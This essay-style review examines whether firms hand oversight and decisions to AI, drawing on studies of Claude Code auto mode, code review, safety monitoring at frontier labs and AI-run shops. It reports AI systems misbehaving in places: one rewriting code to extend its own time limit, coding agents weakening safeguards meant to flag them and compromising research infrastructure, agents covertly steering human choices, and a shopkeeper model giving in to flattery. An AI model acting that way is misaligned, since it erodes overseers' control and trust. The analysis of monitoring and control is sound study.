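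According to Knowledge at Wharton, Bastani and Cachon expect firms to respond in one of three ways, even when people and AI together would do the best work. A firm may delay adopting better AI, choose a less reliable system because it keeps people alert, or rely on AI entirely and accept occasional failures. Only the last option cedes decisions to AI, but competition may favor it because a firm that deliberately chooses worse AI has to compete with firms that don't.

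There is some reason to choose worse AI. In *Human-AI collaboration*, Collins describes an experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua in which recruiters assessed résumés with the help of AI. Those with the better AI spent less time on each résumé and followed its recommendations blindly, while those with the worse AI stayed more alert and critical, and got better at working with it.

Yin and colleagues propose planting errors instead. If the employer inserts a mistake into 5% of tasks and pays $20 for each one caught, checking is worth $1 per task to the reviewer, no matter how rarely the AI fails on its own. In their model, this solves the incentive problem at a fixed cost. But someone has to know the right answers in advance and invent mistakes that look like the AI's real ones, and checking each task still takes the reviewer just as long.

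Sometimes employees stop checking AI's work without the firm choosing this. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models an employee who can do a task by hand, give it to AI and check the result, or give it to AI and not check. In the paper's main example, a person gets the task right 75% of the time and AI 65%. For an employee of middling efficiency who is bad at spotting errors, doing the task by hand is worth 2.0 units, while delegating it unchecked is worth 3.1 because it saves so much effort. That choice lowers the employer's benefit from 6.75 to 4.9. Small differences in ability can also move an employee from doing all the work by hand to delegating all of it, so a firm may lose its oversight suddenly. The convenience of delegating is enough to cause this without pressure from rivals or a decision by managers, as in Hendrycks and colleagues' account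 of enfeeblement.

### Cheap work and expensive checks

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, apply similar reasoning to the whole economy. They compare two costs for every task. In words, their formulas are:

cost to automate = difficulty of the task / (computing power × available knowledge)

cost to verify = expert's wage × time until errors show / expert's experience

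If computing power doubles, the cost to automate a task halves, but the cost to verify the result stays the same. How long errors take to show depends on the task. A programmer learns of some mistakes in milliseconds, but a venture capitalist may need years to find out that an investment was bad. Experienced people can judge the work sooner, but they are scarce and charge more. They gained their experience by doing work that AI now does, so a shortage of junior jobs today may lead to a shortage of expert reviewers later.

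A firm automates a task when doing so costs less than a person's wage, and it can afford to verify the result when that costs less than it is willing to spend on safety. Catalini and colleagues call the tasks that are cheap to automate but too expensive to verify the "Runaway Risk Zone". They expect this zone to grow, because the cost of automation is falling quickly while the cost of verification depends on human time.

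They also explain why a firm might use AI in this zone without checking it. Suppose a check costs $50 and prevents a one-in-a-thousand chance of an error that would do $100,000 of damage, $20,000 of it to the firm. The check prevents $100 of expected damage, so it is worth making. But only $20 of that would fall on the firm, so the firm gains $30 by skipping the check. The other $80 is an externality borne by customers or strangers. A monopolist would skip the check too. Competition matters when a firm would otherwise pay for the check out of caution or conscience, because rivals that skip it can charge $30 less.

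Lawmakers could change this calculation by making the firm pay for more of the damage. But the firm also has to know about the risk, and some errors stay hidden for a long time. Catalini and colleagues give the example of an AI-run hedge fund that earns steady returns by building up a risk nobody sees until the fund collapses.

The theory's weak point is its claim that verification depends on human time. Under the theory, a check counts as verification only as long as nobody can automate it. When a programmer writes a test that a computer can run, that check becomes ordinary work for machines. The claim that people are the bottleneck is therefore partly true by definition. A firm worried about its costs would instead ask how much of its checking it can automate without missing more errors.

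Catalini and colleagues agree that using AI to check AI would be cheap, but they think it would create false confidence, since systems built in the same way tend to miss the same errors. Their model includes a large penalty for this, but they assumed its size rather than measuring it. If they are right, firms that replace human reviewers with AI will look safer than they are. If the penalty is small, the rising cost of human checks matters much less for safety, though people would still have given up part of their role.

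### What users do when AI asks permission

Most of the measurements come from programming, where companies use agents most heavily. By default, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, used to require users to approve each action, such as running a command. Since August 2026, new sessions on its individual and team plans have started in "auto mode" unless the user chose otherwise. In this mode, an automated check allows safe actions and blocks risky ones. In October, Anthropic announced the same default for most of its other apps. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives the company's reasons for the change. Every measure it reports favors the change, but the figures come from a company justifying its own product decision.

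Users approved 97% of permission requests. Most requests are harmless, so even an attentive user would approve nearly all of them, and the approval rate alone does not show carelessness. A better test is whether people notice a request they should refuse. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and gave them coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what was being measured. Partway through each session, one permission request showed an obviously dangerous command.

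The testers caught 143 of these commands (13.6%), while the automated check caught 937 (89%). The testers' catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the automated check's rate stayed the same.

People caught six commands that the automated check missed. If both had reviewed every command and either could have stopped it, they would have caught 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the automated check alone. By that measure, a firm that dropped human approval would lose very little safety and gain a lot of speed.

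That conclusion may be too strong for people working on their own projects. The testers had nothing to lose if a command deleted everything, unlike an engineer looking after a company's customer database. A check can also catch more by blocking more, and the catch rate doesn't count the harmless actions it blocks. The experiment also doesn't settle Catalini and colleagues' worry about shared blind spots, because the organizers chose clearly dangerous commands. The worry is about errors that look right both to the AI that makes them and to the AI that checks them. Even allowing for most of these objections, the human result is bad. If people miss six out of seven obvious dangers, they are unlikely to do well with subtle ones.

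Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the sessions where users approved actions by hand, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and an AI model graded the harm.

Many users had already stopped checking before the company changed the default, so the realistic alternative to an automated check was often no check. By June, 49.5% of those who ran Claude Code from the command line had written a rule that let some commands through without asking, and nearly all of them had a rule broad enough to allow practically anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission requests switched off.

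Among business customers who adopted auto mode, its users also completed about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to a program's code). Early adopters may be more productive anyway, so auto mode probably didn't cause the whole difference. Still, the figure gives managers a reason to drop the approval step, and Anthropic itself presents it as a selling point, though it advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

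### Code review at one company

Approving single commands is tedious. Programmers have an older and better method of oversight, in which a colleague reads a finished pull request before it becomes part of the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines what happened to this practice at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they completed. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

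The company reached its target after ten months. By then AI had written about 90% of the pull requests, and the total number was 3.1 times as high as in early 2025. But there were only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each had about twice as many pull requests to review.

| Share of pull requests with | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
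| Human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated review | 19% | 84% |

The total number of pull requests tripled, so these percentages don't show that human effort increased. People commented on roughly 1.7 times as many pull requests as before, but the number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. The median pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61, so reviewers had more to read in each one.

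The company reduced people's role in the process gradually. Reviewers each kept writing about three commented reviews a month and handled most of the extra load by approving pull requests without comment. The company sent more and more work to automated reviewers, and late in the period it began to approve some pull requests automatically. This is close to what the delay argument predicts. Pull requests written by AI also took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to completion than other pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month. They did not need more rounds of revision, so the delay was probably due to busy reviewers rather than worse code.

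He and colleagues found no sign that quality fell. The share of pull requests that developers later reversed stayed flat or declined slightly. Perhaps the automated reviewers caught what people used to catch, or perhaps the human reviews had never prevented many reversals. The damage may also take longer to appear, since the reversal rate doesn't capture security holes or code that nobody will understand in two years. The study can't distinguish between these explanations. Still, the company gave up much of its human review and saw no harm in the figures it was tracking.

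The case is stronger evidence for premise 3 than for the role of competition. The pressure on the reviewers came from an internal target, and the study doesn't show that a rival forced the company to set it. Conditions at the company were also unusually favorable for AI, with unlimited budgets for the tools and a lot of new code. He et al. regard their estimate of the productivity gain as an upper bound. The pressure on reviewers may also be milder at firms where AI writes less of the code.

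### Whether oversight wears people down

The testers' decline from 17% to 5% happened within a session, and a night's sleep might have reversed it. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that supervising AI also does lasting damage to the abilities it requires. People who approve a constant stream of requests stop paying attention (approval fatigue). People who no longer do the work lose the skill to judge it, and beginners may never acquire it. Lisanne Bainbridge described this in 1983 as an irony of automation. The more a system does by itself, the less prepared its operator is to take over when it fails.

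Mitchell and colleagues add that agents are harder to supervise than earlier automation. An agent produces plans, commands and explanations faster than a person can read them, and some of the explanations are misleading. Experienced developers take shortcuts, such as trusting that an agent will follow its plan or that code is correct if it passes its tests. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that because AI developers train their systems on people's reactions, future systems may learn that bad actions are acceptable if people approve them without thinking.

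There is good evidence for the fatigue, and the tester experiment fits it. The evidence for a lasting loss of skill is thinner. Mitchell and colleagues wrote a position paper, and much of the research they cite studied other kinds of automation, covered only a short period or relied on developers' accounts of their own experience. No one in the tester experiment or at the software company took a skills test before and after a year of supervising agents. If the loss is real, it makes the problem in premise 3 worse over time, because a firm would pay the same wage for reviewers who catch fewer mistakes.

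Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) reported on about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. An AI model rated how well each user seemed to understand the task. Sessions with novices ended in verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for users rated intermediate or better. Experts also delegated more, with each instruction setting off about 12 actions by the agent, compared with five for novices. So people who know a subject well get more out of AI while watching each step less closely. That gives firms a reason to keep such people, though the study does not show that they will stay experts after years of delegating.

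### Losing control or moving it

Data from the same companies also support an objection to premise 3. Anthropic reports that users who approve 97% of individual actions reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes. They may reject a plan just because they wanted something else, not because it is dangerous, but people who reject this many plans are clearly reading them. They have stopped paying attention to small requests but still pay attention to large ones, as a good manager does with a competent employee.

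Users seem to require approval less often as they gain experience with an agent. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) found that users with fewer than 50 sessions of experience let Claude Code run without any approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Over roughly the same range of experience, users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, up from 5%. Anthropic concludes that experienced users still supervise the agent but do so differently, and that good oversight means being able to step in when it matters.

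This is plausible, but the interruptions are weaker evidence than they look. Users who approve every step can object by refusing one, so they have little need to interrupt. Without those approvals, interrupting is the main way to object, so it should become more common even if people are watching less. Users also interrupt mostly for practical reasons, and few seem to be watching for disasters. In 32% of cases the user wanted to correct the agent or tell it something it didn't know, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

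The strongest part of the reply is that people made about 70% of the planning decisions in the 400,000 sessions, such as what to build and what counts as finished. They made about 20% of the decisions about how to carry out those plans, leaving the rest to AI. These figures exclude sessions that run without a person present, which Anthropic describes as a substantial share of activity, so people's share of planning decisions across all use could be lower.

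In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh distinguish three stages at which people can oversee an agent. They can steer it beforehand by setting its task, limits and permissions, monitor it as it works, or audit its work afterwards. If people stop approving each action, they give up one form of monitoring but can still oversee the agent in other ways. At Nuro, a self-driving vehicle company, research agents run overnight in auto mode, and engineers review the finished pull requests in the morning.

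Having the manager set rules in advance, instead of approving each action, removes most of the delay. In the earlier example, AI did nine hours of work in about five and a half minutes, so a hundred such jobs would take it nine hours. If the manager spends one hour setting rules for the whole batch, instead of an hour on each job, the total is ten hours and the manager's share is 10%, the same as before AI. A rival without a manager would again be only 1.1 times as fast. Competition therefore pushes firms much harder to drop approval of each action than to drop limits set in advance.

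Whether an hour spent writing rules can replace a hundred hours of sign-offs depends partly on whether mistakes can be undone. Programmers can usually restore an earlier version of their code. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through its programming interface were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. That is about 8,000 of the roughly one million actions in the sample, and a firm can have a person review those much more easily than all one million. Users don't yet seem to focus their attention this way. People were involved in some way in 87% of the simplest actions and only 67% of the most complex ones, perhaps because step-by-step approval is least practical on long tasks.

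The limits also have to hold when nobody is watching. Passi and Singh describe a 2024 case in which the company Sakana AI tested a system that ran scientific experiments by itself. When an experiment exceeded its time limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiment faster. A limit that an AI system can rewrite gives people no control. Passi and Singh also point out that a pause button isn't much use to somebody who can't tell what the agent has done or when to press it.

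The insurer could drop the approval step safely or recklessly. In the safe version, the head of claims writes the rules for settling claims, caps what the system can pay without approval, and reads a random sample of settled claims every week, including some with planted errors. The system settles claims within the cap on its own, but the head of claims may know more about the business than when approving batches of recommendations without reading them. In the reckless version, the system also proposes the rules, picks the sample and summarizes the results, and the head of claims agrees to all of it. The insurer then has the same procedures on paper but has lost control. Both versions might comply with a law that requires a person's approval.

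Auditing can decay in the same way as approval. If the weekly sample never turns up anything, reading it will start to seem like a waste of time, and the contracting paradox applies to auditors as well as reviewers. Planting errors would help, as would using separate staff who gain nothing from finishing quickly. The company that He and colleagues studied had a target only for output. They recommend that companies also set targets for the depth of review, and decide in advance which changes can go through without a human reader.

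Limits set in advance also become less precise as AI speeds up. At 100 times human speed, one hour of a manager's judgment has to cover 100 jobs to stay at 10% of the total time. At 1,000 times human speed, it has to cover 1,000 jobs, which will differ in more ways than anyone can foresee in an hour. A firm can keep a person in charge at any speed, but as the speed rises, that person's decisions become broader and leave more for the AI system to decide.

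## How much management and judgment firms have handed to AI

According to premise 4, firms let authority follow the work. But a company has several kinds of authority and can hand over one while keeping the others. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) separates doing the work, reviewing it and making decisions. It divides decisions into setting the direction and approving steps that would have severe or hard-to-reverse consequences if they were wrong. The paper was written for Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behavior, and is about AI developers, but its distinctions also apply to the insurer.

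| Authority | At the insurer | AI has it when |
|---|---|---|
| Doing the work | Calculating what a claim is worth | No clerk does the calculation |
| Reviewing the work | Checking payments for errors and fraud | Software can pass a payment that no clerk has seen |
| Setting direction | Choosing which cases to fight and when to tighten the rules | Software changes the rules and people learn of it later |
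| Approving what is hard to undo | Canceling every policy in a flood zone | The cancellation goes ahead without a person's consent |

The insurer starts to cede decisions when software can approve a payment by itself. Handing over direction is more serious, because a mistake in a rule affects every claim settled under it. A firm need not go down the table in order. The owner of a tiny online shop might let AI set prices long before a bank lets it review a loan.

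### Work inside the AI companies

Companies that develop AI have handed the most management and judgment to it, or at least have published the most about doing so. They are unusual because their staff get the newest models first and much of their work is code, which a computer can test.

Before February 2025, Claude wrote a few percent of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase. The share had passed 80% by May 2026, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, and 90% by November. These figures don't measure who decided what the code should do, because Claude's code counts the same whether an engineer specified it in detail or typed one sentence and left the rest to Claude.

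Epoch AI's six-level scale, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy, comes closer to measuring how much authority AI has. At the level called "AI collaborates", agents do large parts of a task under close human direction. At the next level, "AI leads", they do most of it from a broad request, while people supervise, correct and approve the results. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, cited by Pistillo and colleagues, reports that AI led 26% of the company's research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at "AI collaborates" or above, so people still closely directed AI on roughly two thirds of the work. Anthropic did not place any of the work it measured at full autonomy.

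The change since 2025 is large. When Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025, more than half said they could "fully delegate" no more than 20% of their work. Some took "fully delegate" to mean that the work needs no checking, which is a stricter standard than "AI leads", so the two figures are not directly comparable. Staff consistently kept strategy for themselves, along with design decisions that depended on taste or knowledge of the organisation. Many expected this division of work to change.

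OpenAI measured 3.1 workdays of agent effort for each human workday in its research organisation in mid-August, and 5.7 by November. Most of that effort still goes to tasks that the agents can't be trusted to finish alone. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that agents completed 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks without help in October, up from 13% in March. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they assign. In September, OpenAI reported that over half of the successful tasks of that length in the first part of the year involved at least one human intervention.

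### Review by machines

AI soon began to review code as well as write it. An automated reviewer now reads every proposed change to Anthropic's code before it goes in. Anthropic tested the reviewer on old changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs that got past engineers and caused incidents on its website. The company expected human review to become the bottleneck if people could not read code as fast as Claude writes it, and The Decoder reports that this has already happened.

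Anthropic and OpenAI also use AI for safety monitoring, searching transcripts of what agents have done for signs of harmful behavior. At Anthropic, these monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, and people read about 50 of them. The monitors flag one or two transcripts in a thousand, so Pistillo and colleagues calculate that the agents produce 50 to 100 million a week. People therefore read about one transcript in one to two million. At OpenAI, human reviewers see between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000 of the coding agents' sessions.

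These fractions are less alarming than they look. They cover only staff whose job is to look for dangerous behavior, and engineers also see much of what their own agents produce. The summary of *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* omits this qualification when it puts human review at less than 0.01% of agent activity. Most transcripts also record routine work, such as fixing typos, so reading a million of them would reveal little, and fifty well-chosen transcripts could be a reasonable audit.

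AI chooses the fifty that people see, because software first filters and summarizes the flagged transcripts. Anthropic has acknowledged that it did not extensively evaluate the summaries or the human review that follows. OpenAI lists reliability standards for its human reviewers as future work. If the monitors miss the same problems as the agents, the human reviewers will never see them.

Even when the monitors work, people can be slow to act. In one incident at OpenAI, the monitor flagged an agent's behavior within 15 minutes and a person began looking at it three minutes later, but nobody stopped the run for another two and a half hours. If a large incident produced 5,000 flags, reading them at 50 transcripts a week would take nearly two years, although a company would presumably assign more people in an emergency. Agents have also interfered with the monitoring. In October, according to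 EconoTimes, OpenAI reported that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic behavior.

AI already has a good deal of authority over review at these companies. It decides which of its own actions people see, and outsiders can't easily tell how well it does this.

### Who chooses the research

Setting direction can mean choosing the next experiment or choosing what a company should work on for a year. AI has made progress on choosing experiments. In April 2026 Anthropic published a project in which Claude agents worked on an open safety problem, whether a weak AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents proposed hypotheses, tested them and shared their findings. The goal was to close the gap between the weak model's own performance and that of the strong model when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers had closed 23% of the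 gap in about a week. The agents closed 97%, using a combined 800 hours and about $18,000 of computing.

People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells. But the agents designed every experiment, which is skilled work that researchers used to do.

Anthropic also tested whether Claude could judge what to do next in the middle of a project. The company selected 129 moments at which a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed Claude the work up to that point and asked for a next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had ended, compared the suggestion with the researcher's choice. It rated the suggestion better in 51% of cases for the best model of November 2025, and in 64% for the best of April 2026. These figures do not show that Claude has better judgment than the researchers, because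 the test included only moments when they had gone wrong. The improvement over five months is more informative, since both models were compared with the same choices.

People still make the larger choices. When OpenAI sorted its agents' output by stage of research, very little of it was high-level planning. Udinmwen reported that in November the company still described people as central to AI development.

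METR has conducted the only substantial outside check, spending about eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. By Globaia's summary, METR found that AI speeds up development mainly by assisting researchers, and that it cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without them. Some researchers described "signs of life". METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses at the start that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, which is a serious limitation.

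### Decisions that are hard to undo

At both companies, people still decide whether to start a very expensive training run, release a model or scale back a safeguard. The chief executive, the chief scientist, a safety committee or other senior people make the final decision. Pistillo and colleagues accept this and say the handoff to AI has advanced least in decision-making.

Their summary, however, presents the rise in AI-led work from under 1% to 26% as evidence that companies are increasingly handing over safety assessments and deployment decisions. The figure can't support that conclusion, because "AI leads" describes tasks whose results a person approves. An agent can lead the writing of a safety test without any say in whether the company releases the model. The rise is good evidence that people direct the work less closely, but it reveals little about who makes the final decisions.

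A better reason for concern is that the companies have made few promises to keep people in charge of decisions. Anthropic said in a November filing for its share sale that it was considering requiring human approval for certain decisions as AI takes on more of its research, but it did not say which ones. People make the most important decisions today because that is how the companies work, and a company that has not committed to this practice is free to change it.

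People may also keep the right to decide without really deciding, like the head of claims who approved recommendations in batches. The economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole called the right to decide "formal authority" and actual control over decisions "real authority". A chief executive who always accepts an AI system's advice on whether to release a model has only formal authority.

In an Anthropic trial that Pistillo and colleagues cite, researchers secretly assigned AI agents to favor one option in a decision, and people working with those agents chose that option 86% of the time. Some of them might have chosen it anyway, so the figure may overstate the agents' influence. But it is high enough that a signature on a release form should not count as proof that a person made the decision.

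Pistillo and colleagues propose testing executives as well as reviewers with planted errors. A company would occasionally slip bad proposals in among the real ones and count how often executives reject them. The test would be awkward because nobody wants to approve a bad training run, even as a test, but the company could stop the plan after the approval and before the run. Without something like this test, outsiders can check who signs off on a plan but can't tell whether that person made the decision.

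### Whether competition is the cause

Pistillo and colleagues write that strategic advantage and competitive pressure drive companies to hand some management and judgment to AI, and will eventually push them to hand over the rest. Part of their case is that waiting for people slows AI down. Anthropic has reported that Claude sessions spend about 80% of their time waiting for a person. Without any of that waiting, a session could finish up to five times as fast.

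This shows that people are the slow part, but not that rivals are forcing companies to remove them. Little is also lost when a session waits, and an engineer who runs five at once will leave most of them idle at any moment.

The behavior of the companies' leaders is better evidence. On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the industry to improve its models more slowly. Less than two months later, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reported METR's estimate that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, with much of the speedup due to AI. OpenAI published an account of its faster research over the same holiday weekend that its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules, according to *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating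 its own work* (Kahn, 2026).

A firm caught in a race would want everyone to slow down but would be unwilling to do so alone. Anthropic comes close to confirming that it is in this position, because it expects its measures of AI-led work, oversight and computing to shift if the companies coordinate on a slower pace. Its redactions are also consistent with a race, since Anthropic said they were meant to withhold information that could speed up other developers.

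There are less flattering explanations. A company risks little by calling for a general slowdown that nobody expects to happen, and blaming rivals is convenient if it wants to go fast anyway. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public that autumn, and investors like growth. The leaders were also asking for slower progress in what AI can do, which a company could accept while still letting AI review all of its own work.

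OpenAI slowed some of its own work last summer to tighten security, which is evidence on the other side. On July 20, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, the company shut down a service it used for training and restored it with tighter restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In August it required that its Astra model run only in more secure environments, because early tests suggested that Astra might have critical hacking abilities. The computing power for Astra-class experiments fell by 59% in the following week.

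A company facing fierce competition therefore slowed work on its most advanced model without waiting for its rivals to do the same. The sacrifice was limited, because the slowdown lasted only two weeks and other models took up about 85% of the computing power that Astra lost, which kept the researchers busy. The episode shows that a company can pause after a scare despite competition, but not that it could keep a slow human check for years while others did without one.

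Much of the delegation may have no connection to rivals, because people who like a tool enough will use it whether or not a competitor has it. Anthropic's staff told the company in 2025 that they handed over tasks that were boring, easy to check or outside their own expertise. On average, 44% of the work they did with Claude was work they would not have enjoyed doing themselves. One engineer compared this to using Google Maps, at first only for unknown routes and later even for the daily commute. In a survey that posed a hypothetical choice, the median OpenAI researcher would rather lose 40% of the team's staff than its coding agents.

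Usefulness and convenience are enough to explain most of the shift of work and routine review to AI, and competition probably sped it up. The stronger claim is that rivalry makes companies give up checks they want to keep. The clearest sign would be a company that dropped such a check because a rival already had, but Pistillo and colleagues do not give an example.

### Shops and companies run by AI

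A few experiments have put AI directly in charge. In Project Vend, which Anthropic ran with the start-up Andon Labs in 2025, a Claude model managed a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Claude chose the products, set the prices, found suppliers and answered customers, while people stocked the shelves. The shop started with $1,000 and had less than $800 after about a month.

Claude lost money mostly by being too agreeable. Customers talked it into discounts, and it sold metal cubes for less than it had paid. When someone offered $100 for a pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online, Claude only promised to keep the request in mind. For a while, it also told customers to send payments to an account that did not exist.

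Newer models and better tools made the shop mostly profitable later that year. Anthropic also added an AI "chief executive" to supervise the shopkeeper. It reduced the discounts but had much the same weakness as the shopkeeper, approving customers' requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. A simple rule that the shopkeeper must look up costs and delivery times before quoting a price helped more. This is relevant to premise 4 because it suggests that a second AI system is not always a good substitute for a limit set by people.

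Andon Labs went further in 2026, when the AI manager of one of its shops dismissed a worker, a decision that is hard to undo, at least for that worker.

Skyfall AI, a start-up whose founders sold an earlier AI company to Microsoft, plans to buy a small software or online retail company for up to $1 million and have an AI system run it (PYMNTS, *An AI Is About to Become a First-Time CEO*, 2026). The AI would handle pricing, marketing, customer support, finance and operations, while people would only sign the purchase documents, set up the bank accounts and file the taxes. Skyfall aims to double the company's revenue within six months and to publish the results, including any failures. It announced the plan on July 20, so the six months cannot end before January 2027.

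Doubling revenue is a poor test of a chief executive. Anyone can raise revenue by selling below cost, which is close to what Claude did with the metal cubes. Profit over several years would be a better test, though an investor might not want to wait that long.

Job titles are even weaker evidence of how much authority firms have given AI. PYMNTS reports that NetDragon Websoft, a Chinese gaming company, appointed an AI-powered "virtual executive" called Tang Yu as a rotating chief executive. Such an appointment matters only if the system can make decisions that human executives cannot quietly reverse, which the title alone does not establish.

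None of these businesses had to put AI in charge to survive. Their owners wanted to learn something or attract attention, and they chose businesses small enough that failure would lose them little money. The experiments show that a firm can now hand over its direction to AI. Premise 5 requires that such a firm would beat a well-run rival with a human manager, which can't be tested by running a shop in an AI company's own office.

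### Ordinary firms

Firms with more at stake have been more cautious. A November 2026 review found that financial firms still rarely delegated their most consequential decisions entirely to AI. The main exceptions are automated trading and pricing, where people usually set the limits within which the software acts.

Banks that use AI to assess loans may give it different amounts of authority. The system might collect the documents, recommend an answer to a loan officer, or approve small loans by itself under rules that the bank's managers wrote. Only in the last case has the bank formally ceded a decision. A survey that asks managers whether they use AI in making decisions will count all three, so high rates of use do not show that authority has moved. Low rates of full delegation can understate how much authority has moved, because a loan officer who accepts every recommendation has kept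 only formal authority.

The clearest example of an ordinary firm handing over decisions is the software company that He and colleagues studied, which began to approve some code changes automatically. These approvals are real decisions, but they are small and easy to reverse, and the technology chief still set the company's direction.

### How far authority has followed the work

Premise 4 holds today for routine review and for many small choices about how to carry out a task. At the AI companies, it is beginning to hold for the choice of experiments. It doesn't yet hold for the decisions that matter most to the argument, which are what a firm should pursue and whether it should take an irreversible step. People have kept formal authority over those decisions nearly everywhere, but how much real authority they have kept is uncertain.

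This could be a stable division of labor or an early stage of the process that Hendrycks and colleagues describe. The speed of change is a reason for caution, since AI went from leading almost none of Anthropic's research work to leading a quarter of it in six months. Pistillo and colleagues say the companies expect to complete the handoff in 2027 or 2028, with no person directing, reviewing or authorizing the work. But OpenAI, one of the two sources they cite, aims to have an automated researcher working under human supervision by March 2028. Those goals are very different, even though the same AI system might be capable of both. A company that reached OpenAI's goal would have automated nearly all of its research and could still decline to let AI approve a release.

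## What makes firms keep people in charge

A firm that could let AI run everything may still have reasons not to. The simplest is that it loses money on at least some of the mistakes its AI systems make. Courts, legislators and customers give it other reasons.

### Losses from bad delegation

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, makes the best-known case that the market will keep people in control. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI will probably keep improving indefinitely, but write that "poorly controlled AI will be too error prone to make business sense". They expect more jobs to consist of telling AI systems exactly what to do and checking that they do it, much as factory work shifted from manual labor to running machines. Companies will be tempted to let AI handle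 whole processes, which makes those processes harder to understand and correct, but Narayanan and Kapoor think the risk of accidents will keep companies from going too far.

They agree with the argument they oppose on one point. If a person has to approve every action, they write, the person either becomes a rubber stamp or loses to a less safe competitor. They trust other kinds of control instead, such as audits, limits on what a system can access, automatic shutoffs and making actions reversible.

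Their confidence depends on the belief that AI alone will not do much better than people working with AI. They concede that chess is an exception, since a person paired with a chess program can hardly do better than follow its advice, but they think few real tasks are like that. If choosing which claims to fight were like chess, a head of claims who overruled the software would lose the insurer money, and competition would lead insurers to remove people from these decisions rather than keep them in charge.

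Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is self-driving cars. Waymo was cautious and became the leader in safety. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its license and was about to shut down when they wrote. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which had a notoriously lax safety culture. Narayanan and Kapoor think that safety helped cause these outcomes. It probably did, but a regulator took away Cruise's license, so the market was not the only cause. Narayanan himself relies on both markets and regulation. O'Reilly, a technology publisher, quotes him as saying that safety is "amenable to well-understood market and regulatory interventions". Waymo also succeeded with cars that have no driver. Its caution made the automation reliable, and a cautious insurer could likewise improve its automation until it no longer needed a head of claims.

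Kapoor and Narayanan have held to their position. In *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (2025), Kapoor and several co-authors argued that until much stronger AI arrives, rare errors will cause AI systems to keep failing at routine tasks, even after they have mastered existing benchmarks. In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan repeated in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, that AI would change the labor market slowly because companies must first build products, reorganize their work and deal with regulation. Slow adoption gives people time to respond, but it doesn't determine whether they will stay in charge.

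The fear of losses also weakens as AI becomes more reliable. Suppose a wrong decision costs the insurer $2,000, and a person can check a decision for $20 and catch any error. If the software gets 5% of decisions wrong, an unchecked decision costs the insurer $100 on average, so checking saves money. At an error rate of 0.5%, the average cost is $10, and the insurer saves money by letting the errors through. This calculation omits the harm to a customer who is ruined by a wrongly refused claim but never sues.

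### Firms that hired people back

Some firms have found that they automated too much. International Business Times UK's *Firms That Replaced Human Workers With AI Are Now Having to Rehire* (2026) reported in November that companies including Ford and Klarna, a Swedish payments company, were rehiring after AI had not delivered the results they expected. In July, the same outlet's *The Great AI Layoff Didn't Go As Planned* (2026) described employers who reversed cuts because the savings had not appeared. Another article that month, *AI Layoffs Backfire* (2026), reported that companies were paying more to rehire workers after finding that AI could not replace their judgment and empathy.

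In 2024 Klarna announced that its customer service chatbot was doing the work of 700 people. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said the company had shrunk its staff by about 40%, partly through AI and partly by not replacing people who left (reprinted in Sina's *瑞典金融科技公司Klarna*, 2026). The same month he told Bloomberg that putting cost first had lowered the quality of service, and Klarna began hiring people so that customers could always reach a person.

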